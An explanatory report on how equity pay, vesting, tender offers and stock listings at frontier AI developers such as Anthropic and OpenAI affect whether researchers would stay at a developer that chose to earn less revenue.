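# Commercial success, equity pay and where AI researchers choose to work

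## The question: would researchers leave a developer that gave up revenue?

Frontier developers are the few organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete for the same researchers and pay them largely in shares. The price of those shares depends mostly on what investors expect the company to earn. A developer that chose to earn less would have less to offer the people who build its models, and some of them might leave. How many would leave, and whether the developer could keep up without them, matters to anyone who hopes that a developer might one day put safety ahead of sales.

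Suppose a developer has already secured the compute (processing capacity) it needs to train, study and run its models. It could use that compute to make its models better at programming and better as agents, which are models that work through tasks of many steps on their own. Coding and agent products earn the most, but the developer decides to prioritize other skills, such as finding faults in other AI models or working out whether a planned safeguard would hold. Customers will pay something for these skills, but less. The developer's revenue grows more slowly than its rivals' revenue, and both its investors and its staff notice.

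Revenue has to pay for compute as well as people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A developer without sales could run out of compute long before anyone resigned. But a government, a philanthropist or a rich parent company might pay for the compute, and the developer would still have to keep its researchers. Treating the compute as secured isolates the problem of keeping them.

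### What the researchers do, and for whom

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic sorted its research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for example by making training more efficient. Work on "alignment capabilities" develops ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests whether such training has worked, for instance by examining a model's inner workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, as safety research, but the technique also makes models easier to sell. A developer that put safety first would therefore not have to drop everything that earns money.

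Much of this work needs a large model to study, and few people have made one. To do so, a team runs many small experiments and extrapolates from them with scaling laws, which predict how performance rises with compute and data. It then commits a great deal of compute to a single training run that can last for months. Mistakes at that scale are expensive, and small experiments do not always reveal them in advance. Hardly anyone can practise this at a university, because universities lack the compute. Outsiders also can't learn it just by reading. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it generally does not publish its capabilities research. The experience therefore moves with the people who have it. Several of the people who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws in 2019, and their team led the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

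In *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Axios wrote that rival developers hire "from the same small pool of researchers". It added that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams, so an equally able newcomer does not immediately replace someone who leaves.

Unlike some other employers in this market, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI sales for their income. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Equity pay consists of shares in the employer or rights to shares. At a company like Anthropic, its worth follows the valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by the price of its latest share sale. If investors decide that AI sales will disappoint, the company has no other business to support the value of its shares.

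Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to companies that grew rich on advertising, and their researchers hold shares in the parent company. If either group sold less AI, the value of its researchers' pay would fall much less than it would at a company that depends on selling AI, although the parent's share price now also reflects some of investors' hopes for AI.

Other developers earn little. Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, start-ups co-founded by former OpenAI executives, began with investors' money, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. OpenAI was in the same position when it announced a new corporate structure in 2019, with around 100 employees and a focus on research rather than commercial products (OpenAI, 2019).

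A start-up with no sales can still have a high valuation, because investors are paying for revenue they expect later. A researcher's shares would lose value on news that this revenue is not coming. Investors get such news when a developer gives up revenue, meaning that it chooses to earn less than it could. This can range from holding back one product to selling nothing. A young company that has not yet started to sell has given investors no such news, so its success in hiring is weak evidence about a developer that renounced sales for good.

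Company law gives some developers room to forgo revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list its shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against a stated public purpose. After the listing, Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake will be able to elect most of the board. Outside investors would find it hard to force such a company to maximise its revenue. But its staff can resign, and that may constrain it more than investors do.

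### The argument in five premises

The argument that researchers would leave, and that their leaving would be fatal to the developer, needs five premises. The version below is a reconstruction, because the parts appear in company announcements, interviews and blog posts but seldom together.

1. Much of researchers' pay is equity, and the worth of that equity rests on the revenue that investors expect.
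2. Researchers choose employers largely by pay and by frontier standing, that is, by whether the developer's models are among the best.
3. Giving up revenue would cut both pay and frontier standing by enough to make many researchers leave.
4. No other money or motive would fill the gap.
5. The developer could not stay at the frontier without those who left.

If all five hold, a developer that gave up revenue would drop behind for want of people, even with all the compute it wanted.

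The argument works only if the "many" who leave include people the developer cannot do without. A developer might lose a third of its staff but keep everyone who knows how to carry out a large training run, or it might be crippled by losing a dozen people. The number of departures alone would not show how badly the developer had been harmed.

The second gap between revenue and frontier standing is that a developer with the same compute can earn less without building worse models. It loses standing only to the extent that the skills that sell a model are also the ones researchers judge it by. Coding is both, so the developer in the example above would probably lose standing with its own researchers as well as revenue. A developer could instead train a very strong model and not sell it. Anthropic did something like this in 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring and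 chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The company lost early sales, but the model was no worse. The argument can cover this kind of restraint only if it rests on pay alone.

The premise that nothing else would fill the gap is the hardest to defend, because it is false if any one substitute, or several together, would be enough. A patron could pay high salaries in cash. A parent company could offer its own shares. Some researchers might accept less money for work that they think matters, or for more freedom in choosing it.

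### Who has argued for it, and who disputes it

People in the field assume this argument more often than they defend it. When developers explain publicly why they need revenue, they talk mostly about compute, access to frontier models and influence over the rest of the industry, and mention staff only briefly, if at all.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement is an early and fairly plain statement of the link between equity and hiring. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which cannot give its employees shares. It wrote that it would need billions of dollars for compute and for "attracting and retaining talented people", and it set up a company that could offer "startup-like equity". This supports the idea that researchers want equity, but it is weaker evidence that they would leave if revenue came second. OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn, at 100 times the investment for the first investors,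 and had all of them sign agreements that its mission came before their financial stake. It evidently expected people to join on those terms.

Irpan (2020), writing as an outsider in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, defended the steps OpenAI was taking. He argued that they were necessary for a group that thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) might arrive soon and wanted any influence over machine learning. He also described a loop in its hiring. A company with a founding mission like OpenAI's attracts people who expect the technology early, their presence makes the company act on that expectation, and this attracts more of them. If he was right, a developer's staff are not a random sample of researchers, and how they would react to a loss of revenue depends on what drew them there.

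Anthropic justifies commercial success by the research it allows. In 2023 the company argued that some safety work is possible only on frontier models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls commercial success "central to our mission". The reasons it gives are that commercial success allows research on frontier models and greater influence on policy and industry norms, and it does not include hiring among them.

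Hiring is also absent from the two main justifications that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports for Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models become, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause on its own if the safeguards were not ready. It argued that a developer that slowed down while others did not would fall behind and lose its "ability to do safety research". It also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit how capable its models had become. Losing staff could be one way a slower developer falls behind, but Anthropic's stated reasoning does not depend on it.

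Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of that policy, has come closest to stating the argument outright. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he imagined Anthropic announcing that it was out of the race and would slow down. He said its rivals would be delighted and would add that "this is even good for our recruiting", because they could more easily hire people who want to be on the frontier and want to win. His claim is about being at the frontier rather than about pay. The developer he imagined had also left the race, whereas one with secured compute could keep training large models and sell less. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success through his wife, its president and co-founder. But he also argued in the same interview that a company that behaves responsibly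 can gain a recruiting advantage, which then pushes its competitors to improve.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put that opposing view most fully, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. If restraint attracts researchers, the staff a developer gains could make up for the revenue it gives up.

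Amodei gave no figures in that passage, and he was writing within weeks of filing to sell shares to the public. The larger difficulty is that his recruits joined a company that was both responsible and growing very fast, so their choice does not show whether they would have joined a responsible company that was poor. Amodei concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had recommended that developers slow down together, partly because coordination would spare them from "sacrificing commercial advantage". He seems to think that modest restraint attracts people but that a large sacrifice made alone may not, which leaves open how much a developer could give up before it lost that appeal.

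A developer might lose some researchers by practising restraint, but it could also lose others by abandoning restraint it had promised. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a LessWrong post about the new policy, one reader called the end of the unilateral pause a broken promise and wrote that many people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had been promised what, or who had made important plans because of it.

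## Equity pay: how a company's value becomes a researcher's pay

Premise 1 is that researchers receive much of their pay as equity and that its value depends on the revenue investors expect. Testing either claim requires some knowledge of how share grants work.

### From an offer letter to shares

An offer to a researcher usually includes a salary, perhaps a bonus, and an equity grant that the company states in dollars and converts into shares at its current share price. If a share costs $100, a $1 million grant comes to 10,000 shares. The number of shares then stays fixed, so the grant's dollar value rises and falls with the share price.

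The 10,000 shares become the researcher's own through vesting, typically over four years. Most start-ups add a cliff, a minimum period of work before any shares vest. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a quarter of the grant vests after one year and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly instalments. A researcher who leaves after eleven months gets no shares, while one who leaves after twelve keeps 2,500 and loses the other 7,500.

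OpenAI cut its cliff, the waiting period before equity starts to vest, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would end it altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. Ending the cliff also lets a recruit who dislikes the company leave after three months and keep three months' worth of shares. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in summer 2025.

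Equity grants take several legal forms, including stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share later at an exercise price, which is normally the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. If the exercise price is $100, the holder gains $200 if the share reaches $300 and nothing if it falls to $80. An RSU is a promise to give the holder a share once the unit vests. The holder pays nothing for the share, so if its price falls to $80, the RSU is still worth $80. Young companies tend to grant options and move to RSUs as the share price rises. Anthropic has used both.

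OpenAI long used its own form of equity pay, the profit participation unit. The units gave holders a claim on part of the company's future profits, up to a cap, but no ownership of the company. Staff could treat them much like shares because investors bought them at prices that followed OpenAI's valuation. OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

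The United States taxes an RSU's value on the day of delivery as ordinary income, and a high earner in California can lose about half of it to tax. Private companies often delay delivery until they list or are sold, so that staff do not owe tax on shares they cannot sell. Options can be harder on staff who leave, because many companies give them only about three months to exercise vested options. They must pay the exercise price, and often tax as well, or lose the options.

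Because a single grant runs out after four years, companies add top-up grants, often every year, at the current share price. The grants overlap, so a researcher who stays always has unvested shares ahead of her. If she leaves, she gives up those shares and the grants she could expect later. Vested shares she already owns should not affect the decision, because she keeps them wherever she works. If the share price collapses, she loses the same amount on them whether she stayed or left.

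### What growth does to a grant

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. Suppose a researcher joined that month with a grant of 10,000 RSUs, worth $1 million at a hypothetical price of $100 each. By May 2026 the company's valuation had reached $965 billion, 5.3 times as much. The value of her grant would have grown by less, because part of the increase was money that investors had paid for new shares.

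A post-money valuation includes that new cash. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, as Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, so the shares that already existed were worth $350 billion. In May it raised another $65 billion, according to *AI company Anthropic files to list shares, heating up race with OpenAI* (2026). Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists the resulting $965 billion as post-money too, which leaves $900 billion for the existing shares. The price of one share therefore rose by

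(350 / 183) × (900 / 380) ≈ 1.91 × 2.37 ≈ 4.5 times.

The imaginary $100 share is now worth about $453, and the grant about $4.5 million. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because Anthropic was also issuing shares to thousands of new employees.

If the price then stayed at $453 until her first anniversary, she could leave with vested shares worth $1.1 million, but she would give up $3.4 million in unvested ones. A rival would have to make up for that loss before its offer left her better off. A colleague who joined in May with the same $1 million grant would have received only about 2,200 shares.

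The same grant would have done much less elsewhere:

| Employer | Later worth of a $1 million grant |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 to May 2026 | about $4.5 million |
| A listed company worth $4 trillion whose shares rise by 20% | $1.2 million |
| A company that stays at $183 billion and issues no shares | $1 million |
| A company still at $183 billion after selling $30 billion of new shares | about $0.84 million |

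In the last case the valuation is flat, but the share price has fallen by 16% because $30 billion of the $183 billion is the new investors' money.

Google roughly matches the listed company in the table. It pays its staff in RSUs and has a market value above $4 trillion, so their gains are more predictable but more limited, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article on departures from Google. A $4 trillion company would have to reach about $18 trillion to match Anthropic's rise.

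In September 2025, nobody could have counted on that rise. A share price already includes the growth investors expect, so to an investor a $1 million grant is worth about $1 million at any of these companies on the day of the offer. Anthropic's offer was better only if investors had underestimated the company, so a recruit drawn by the shares must have believed they had.

Future growth matters more to such a recruit than present revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Investors valued the company at roughly 40 times the December figure in February, and at about 20 times the current figure in May. The February price already included some expected growth, and the share price rose as far as it did because sales grew even faster than investors had assumed. A developer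 can therefore disappoint its shareholding staff while its sales are still rising, if they rise more slowly than investors had assumed.

### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Stock pay rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and cash pay by $510 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's registration filing. Stock must therefore have made up at least 60% of the total.

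The proportion is similar at OpenAI's British subsidiary. In 2025 it had an average of 110 employees and paid them about £87 million in wages and £168 million in share awards, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a Chinese report on the subsidiary's accounts. That is about £2.3 million each, two-thirds of it equity. The report adds that the largest packages go to leading researchers on frontier models, so the average for all staff may understate how much of a researcher's pay is equity.

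OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees. The total equaled 46% of the year's projected revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Tech Startup In History*. At the large technology companies in the Journal's comparison, stock pay averaged about 6% of revenue in the year before they went public. OpenAI told investors to expect its stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030.

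The figures were much larger when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates the total by valuing 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs at the offer price of $83. The total doesn't subtract tax or the roughly $5 billion it would cost to exercise the options.

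It also leaves out shares that people already own. Fore estimates the fortunes of the seven founders at about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. Founders usually own their shares outright, so the $232 billion probably excludes most of that $139 billion. Former employees may hold some of the options, in which case the average for current staff is too high.

The mean overstates what a typical employee has. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million. Fore gives a lower count of at least 400 for the richest group. If 2,800 is about right, the median employee has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. The gap reflects when people joined. The average exercise price of the options is $2.91, so a typical early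 option has grown almost thirtyfold, but most of the staff joined after the end of 2024, when Anthropic had about 940 employees.

None of the RSUs in the $232 billion total had vested by the day of the listing. At $83 each, they were worth $85 billion, or $16 million per employee, and staff would normally forfeit them if they left. At least 37% of the total therefore gave staff a reason to stay, and more did if some of the options were also unvested.

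Anthropic's pay costs look small beside these holdings. Kabir (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the company recorded $1.7 billion of employee compensation in the third quarter, about $107,000 per person per month. At that rate, an employee would take 34 years to earn $44 million. The gap is so large because accountants generally value a share grant on the day the company makes it and don't count later rises in the share price as pay. A patron who matched Anthropic's recorded pay in cash would therefore fall far short of what its staff have gained.

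### Why companies pay in shares

A company could instead sell new shares to investors and pay its staff in cash. Young start-ups often lack the cash, but Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It has committed far more than that, mostly to compute, but $1.7 billion a quarter for staff is small compared with either sum.

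*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2005) compared three explanations for equity pay, using data on the options that American companies granted to employees below the top ranks. The data fitted two of them, that equity helps to keep staff and that it attracts people who are optimistic about the company. The paper rejected the familiar explanation, that owners work harder, because one employee among thousands has too little effect on the share price. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, an Anthropic researcher with $10 million in shares would gain less than $700 by making the company $100 million more valuable.

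Oyer (2004) had worked out the first of these in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*. When an industry does well, its companies bid more for one another's staff. An employer that paid only in cash would have to keep renegotiating salaries or lose people. Shares tend to rise in value at the same time, so paying in shares keeps pay in line with outside offers without renegotiation. In bad times, both the shares and the outside offers fall.

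This works only while the employer's shares move with the rest of the industry. A slump across all AI companies would cut both a researcher's pay and her outside offers, so she might well stay. If only one developer gave up revenue, its shares would fall while its rivals kept bidding for researchers. Oyer's model therefore supports the argument that researchers would leave that developer, but it also implies that each developer would lose fewer people if all of them slowed down together.

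If people expect a company to beat the market's forecast, they value its shares above the market price and will accept less cash to get them. They would also be the most disappointed if the company announced plans to grow more slowly, unless their optimism was about something other than money.

Hall and Murphy (2002) made the opposite point in *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*. An employee may have most of her wealth in one company and cannot sell shares that have not vested, so she bears a risk that an investor can reduce by spreading money over hundreds of companies. This risk makes her value the shares below their market price. Suppose she has $1 million in savings and a grant with an even chance of ending up worth $8 million or nothing. A well-diversified investor might pay close to $4 million for the grant. With it, she will finish with either $9 million or $1 million. If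 every doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, which is a fairly mild aversion to risk, she would accept a certain total of $3 million instead, because tripling that to $9 million would matter as much to her as losing two-thirds of it. The grant is therefore worth $2 million to her, half of what the investor would pay.

For researchers like her, a patron could replace a grant with less cash than its market value. The discount shrinks once staff can sell their vested shares and diversify, which depends on tender offers and on when any lock-up ends. It disappears for someone optimistic enough about the company. Hall and Murphy studied executives, and Oyer and Schaefer used data from ordinary companies around the time of the dot-com boom, so neither study can show whether the discount or optimism has the larger effect among AI researchers. That so many of these researchers are willing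 to take most of their pay in shares suggests optimism has had the larger effect.

In *The Trouble with Stock Options* (2003), Hall and Murphy argued that companies granted options too freely because options used no cash and, under the accounting rules of the time, seldom counted as an expense. American companies must now record the expense, but many also publish a profit figure that excludes it. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but a profit once it excluded stock pay and the cost of matching employees' donations.

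### Valuable shares with little revenue

Premise 1 would fail if a company could keep its shares valuable with no prospect of revenue. Rivian, a maker of electric vehicles, paid staff in stock and had no revenue in the year before its 2021 listing, according to the Journal's analysis. Investors paid $78 a share because they expected it to sell a great many trucks. During 2022 its revenue rose from almost nothing to about $1.7 billion, yet by the end of the year the shares had lost roughly three-quarters of their offer price. Rising interest rates hurt most young companies that year, but Rivian had also halved its production forecast. Investors had come to expect less, so its staff lost money even though sales were growing.

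OpenAI is a milder case. *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the company made $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and lost $21 billion. Investors still valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Ubirata Online, a Brazilian news site. That was about 65 times its 2025 revenue. Premise 1 allows for such a gap because it refers to expected revenue.

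Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, fits this pattern less well. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to co-found it, and its sales were still small three years later, when Google paid about $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought him back. 凤凰网 relays a report that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. Google was paying largely for people, and Character.AI's business prospects had little effect on the price. A developer that gave up revenue might likewise keep some of its share value, as long as a richer company might want to buy it for its researchers. That value would depend on what the buyer expected to earn from the researchers' work, and the buyer could move them back to commercial products.

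## Tender offers and stock market listings: turning shares into cash

Researchers at a private company cannot easily sell their shares, because the shares don't trade on an exchange and the company can usually block a private sale. Staff at American start-ups once waited for a stock market listing to sell, but according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026), the median company is now more than twelve years old when it lists, about twice as old as a generation ago. Few researchers stay anywhere that long. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore let staff sell some shares earlier, through tender offers, and Anthropic listed in November 2026. These sales make equity pay worth more to researchers, but the cash also makes it easier for them to leave.

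### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, a private company lets some holders sell vested shares at a single price during a short window. The company normally finds the buyers, agrees on a price with them, and decides who may sell and how much.

*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes the December 2024 tender offer in which the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock. The price was $210 a share, in line with OpenAI's funding round two months earlier. Only people who had received their equity more than two years before could sell, and each could sell at most $10 million. About 400 current and former employees qualified, and the company then employed more than 2,000 people. If they offered more stock than SoftBank would buy, current staff had priority, and former staff could count on selling only $2 million each.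 The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so up to $400 million of it might have gone unsold.

Suppose an engineer was three years into a four-year vesting schedule for 100,000 shares at the time of that sale. She would have had 75,000 vested shares, worth $15.75 million. Under the cap, she could have sold 47,619 of them for $10 million before tax and kept the other 27,381 for a later sale. If she had then resigned, she would have lost only her 25,000 unvested shares, worth $5.25 million.

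A tender offer pays shareholders for existing shares, so the number of shares stays the same, whereas in a funding round the company issues new shares and keeps the money. Companies often run the two together because the investors in the round have just agreed on a price. If the company buys the shares, the tender is also a buyback, which uses the company's cash and leaves fewer shares held by others. After a listing, shareholders can sell on an exchange at that day's market price and no longer need the company to find a buyer.

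Until a company lists its shares, a researcher can sell her vested shares only when the company allows it, even if she now works elsewhere. This gives the company a hold over its staff beyond vesting. OpenAI once made it harder for former employees to take part in its share sales and penalised those who had joined competitors. After criticism, it told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would take part equally, although the SoftBank sale still put former staff second if demand fell short. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify as sellers.

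### The main sales so far

| Sale | Valuation | Amount | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | about $27 billion | not public | investors |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | about $6.6 billion | investors |
| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | $350 billion | less than investors wanted | investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | OpenAI itself |

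According to The Information, OpenAI had only 400 employees at the time of the 2023 sale, in which staff sold rights to future profits rather than shares. Another sale was pending that November when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum. They received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the others averaged roughly $8 million each. Smalera, who writes for a company that brokers private shares, argues that OpenAI designed the sale to keep the people most likely to receive large outside offers. He concedes a simpler explanation, that early employees were due a return after years of waiting. But the higher limit helped only people with more than $10 million of shares to sell,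 which gives his argument some support.

Anthropic's employees, by contrast, sold less stock than investors were willing to buy in a sale that closed in April 2026. In February, the company was planning the sale at the same valuation as the funding round it was negotiating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outlook Business put the size of the employee sale at $5 billion to $6 billion. Shares that an employee sold for $1 million in April were worth about $2.4 million by the end of May.

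Employees who kept their shares presumably expected faster growth than the buyers did, or a better chance to sell soon. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing. These employees kept more of their wealth tied to Anthropic's future revenue than the sellers did, so they would have lost more if the company had then decided to forgo some of that revenue.

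In August 2026 OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money buying shares from its employees. That was more than half of its 2025 revenue, and it made a large loss that year. In effect, it was passing investors' cash on to its staff.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic's listing raised far more money for the company than for its staff. Shares sold for $83 each, and existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares on offer, according to Anthropic (2026). Buyers paid $93.5 billion before fees, and $91.6 billion of that went to the company.

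Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they reached $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). A holding worth $10 million at the offer price was worth $8.9 million at the low and $14.8 million at the high, about a week later.

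Most employees could not sell much at any of these prices. A lock-up bars insiders from selling for a period after a listing, so that their shares do not flood the market. Many lock-ups end all at once after about six months, but Anthropic's ends in stages:

| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million, held by staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
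| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million more |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million more |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million more |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million more |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | about 1.7 billion more |
| The rest of the following year | further releases about every two weeks after each set of results |

MarketWatch took these figures from the prospectus. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that Anthropic would issue for options, RSUs and convertible notes, so holders can sell only about a tenth of them by 2 February. The later releases include investors' shares as well as employees'.

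The first release was limited to 10% of the staff group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Even so, the 315 million shares released were worth $26 billion at the offer price, about four times what OpenAI's staff sold in October 2025. MarketWatch cautions that outsiders cannot yet tell how many of those shares the holders sold.

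The lock-up puts former employees in the same group as current ones, so staying does not release a researcher's vested shares any sooner. It gives her no extra reason to stay, but it delays the cash that could make leaving easier.

Many of Anthropic's staff have probably vested very little. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been there for about nine months. With an ordinary one-year cliff, more than half the staff would not yet own any shares from their first grants. Early employees can raise the most cash and are also more likely to know how the company trains its largest models. Losing a few of them could do more damage than losing a larger number of recent recruits.

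OpenAI is still not listed, so its employees depend on the share sales it chooses to arrange. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying OpenAI wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

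### Whether cash keeps researchers or frees them

A researcher may stay at a company because she expects to be able to sell her shares one day and, for example, buy a house. If the company favours current staff in its tender offers, she also has a reason to stay until the next one. Once she has sold her shares, she may have enough money to retire, start a company or take a job that pays much less.

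The amount of cash she already has changes how much the rest of her equity can influence her. Consider again the researcher with $1 million in savings, to whom a grant with an even chance of paying $8 million or nothing was worth $2 million. Now suppose that she has already sold other shares and has $10 million in the bank. With the grant, she will finish with either $18 million or $10 million. If every doubling of her wealth still matters equally to her, she values that as highly as a certain

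√(18 × 10) ≈ $13.4 million.

The same grant is now worth $3.4 million to her, because she can bear the risk more easily. A rival would have to pay somewhat more than before to replace it with cash. But giving it up would leave her only about 25% worse off, compared with 67% if she had $1 million in savings. Having more cash therefore makes her much more willing to leave for something she would rather do. It should also make her more willing to stay at a developer whose shares were falling, if she cared about its work.

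The best evidence on listings comes from inventors at ordinary American companies. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared nearly 1,500 companies that listed between 1985 and 2003 with just over 300 that filed to list but withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, which would skew a simple comparison, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their research, so which of two similar companies ends up listed depends partly on luck.

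A stock market listing made a company's inventors about 18% more likely to leave. It also reduced the quality of the company's own inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but the number of patents did not fall. Inventors who stayed produced less influential work than before. Listed companies also hired more new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

These results fit the idea that cash frees people to leave, but a listing also changes much else about a company. Managers may begin to avoid risky research because shareholders are watching, and inventors may leave because the work has become duller. Bernstein found some support for this explanation, as the decline in quality was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was better protected from shareholders. Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the votes, so shareholder pressure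 may give its researchers less reason to leave than it gave the inventors in the study.

Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of money in *Going Entrepreneurial? IPOs and New Firm Creation*. They used American census records that link workers to employers, and market movements after companies filed to list. Listing increased departures to start-ups but not to established companies. They also found evidence that share grants had made some employees rich enough to accept the risk of joining a new company. If AI researchers behave the same way, Anthropic should worry more about staff leaving to found new AI developers than about staff moving to Google.

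Neither study covers employees with shareholdings as large as those of Anthropic's employees, or an industry in which a start-up can raise billions of dollars before it has a product. Both differences could make departures more common. But many AI researchers can leave for a new venture without first becoming rich, because investors will pay them well from the start. A listing therefore does less to help them leave than it did for a typical inventor in the 1990s.

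There is little direct evidence yet from the AI developers themselves. *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* (Palazzolo) appeared on the day the company listed, but two weeks of trading under a lock-up are not enough to settle the question. In the best-known recent resignation, the approaching listing evidently did not persuade Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, to stay. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how he quit in September over safety concerns and joined a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day trading began.

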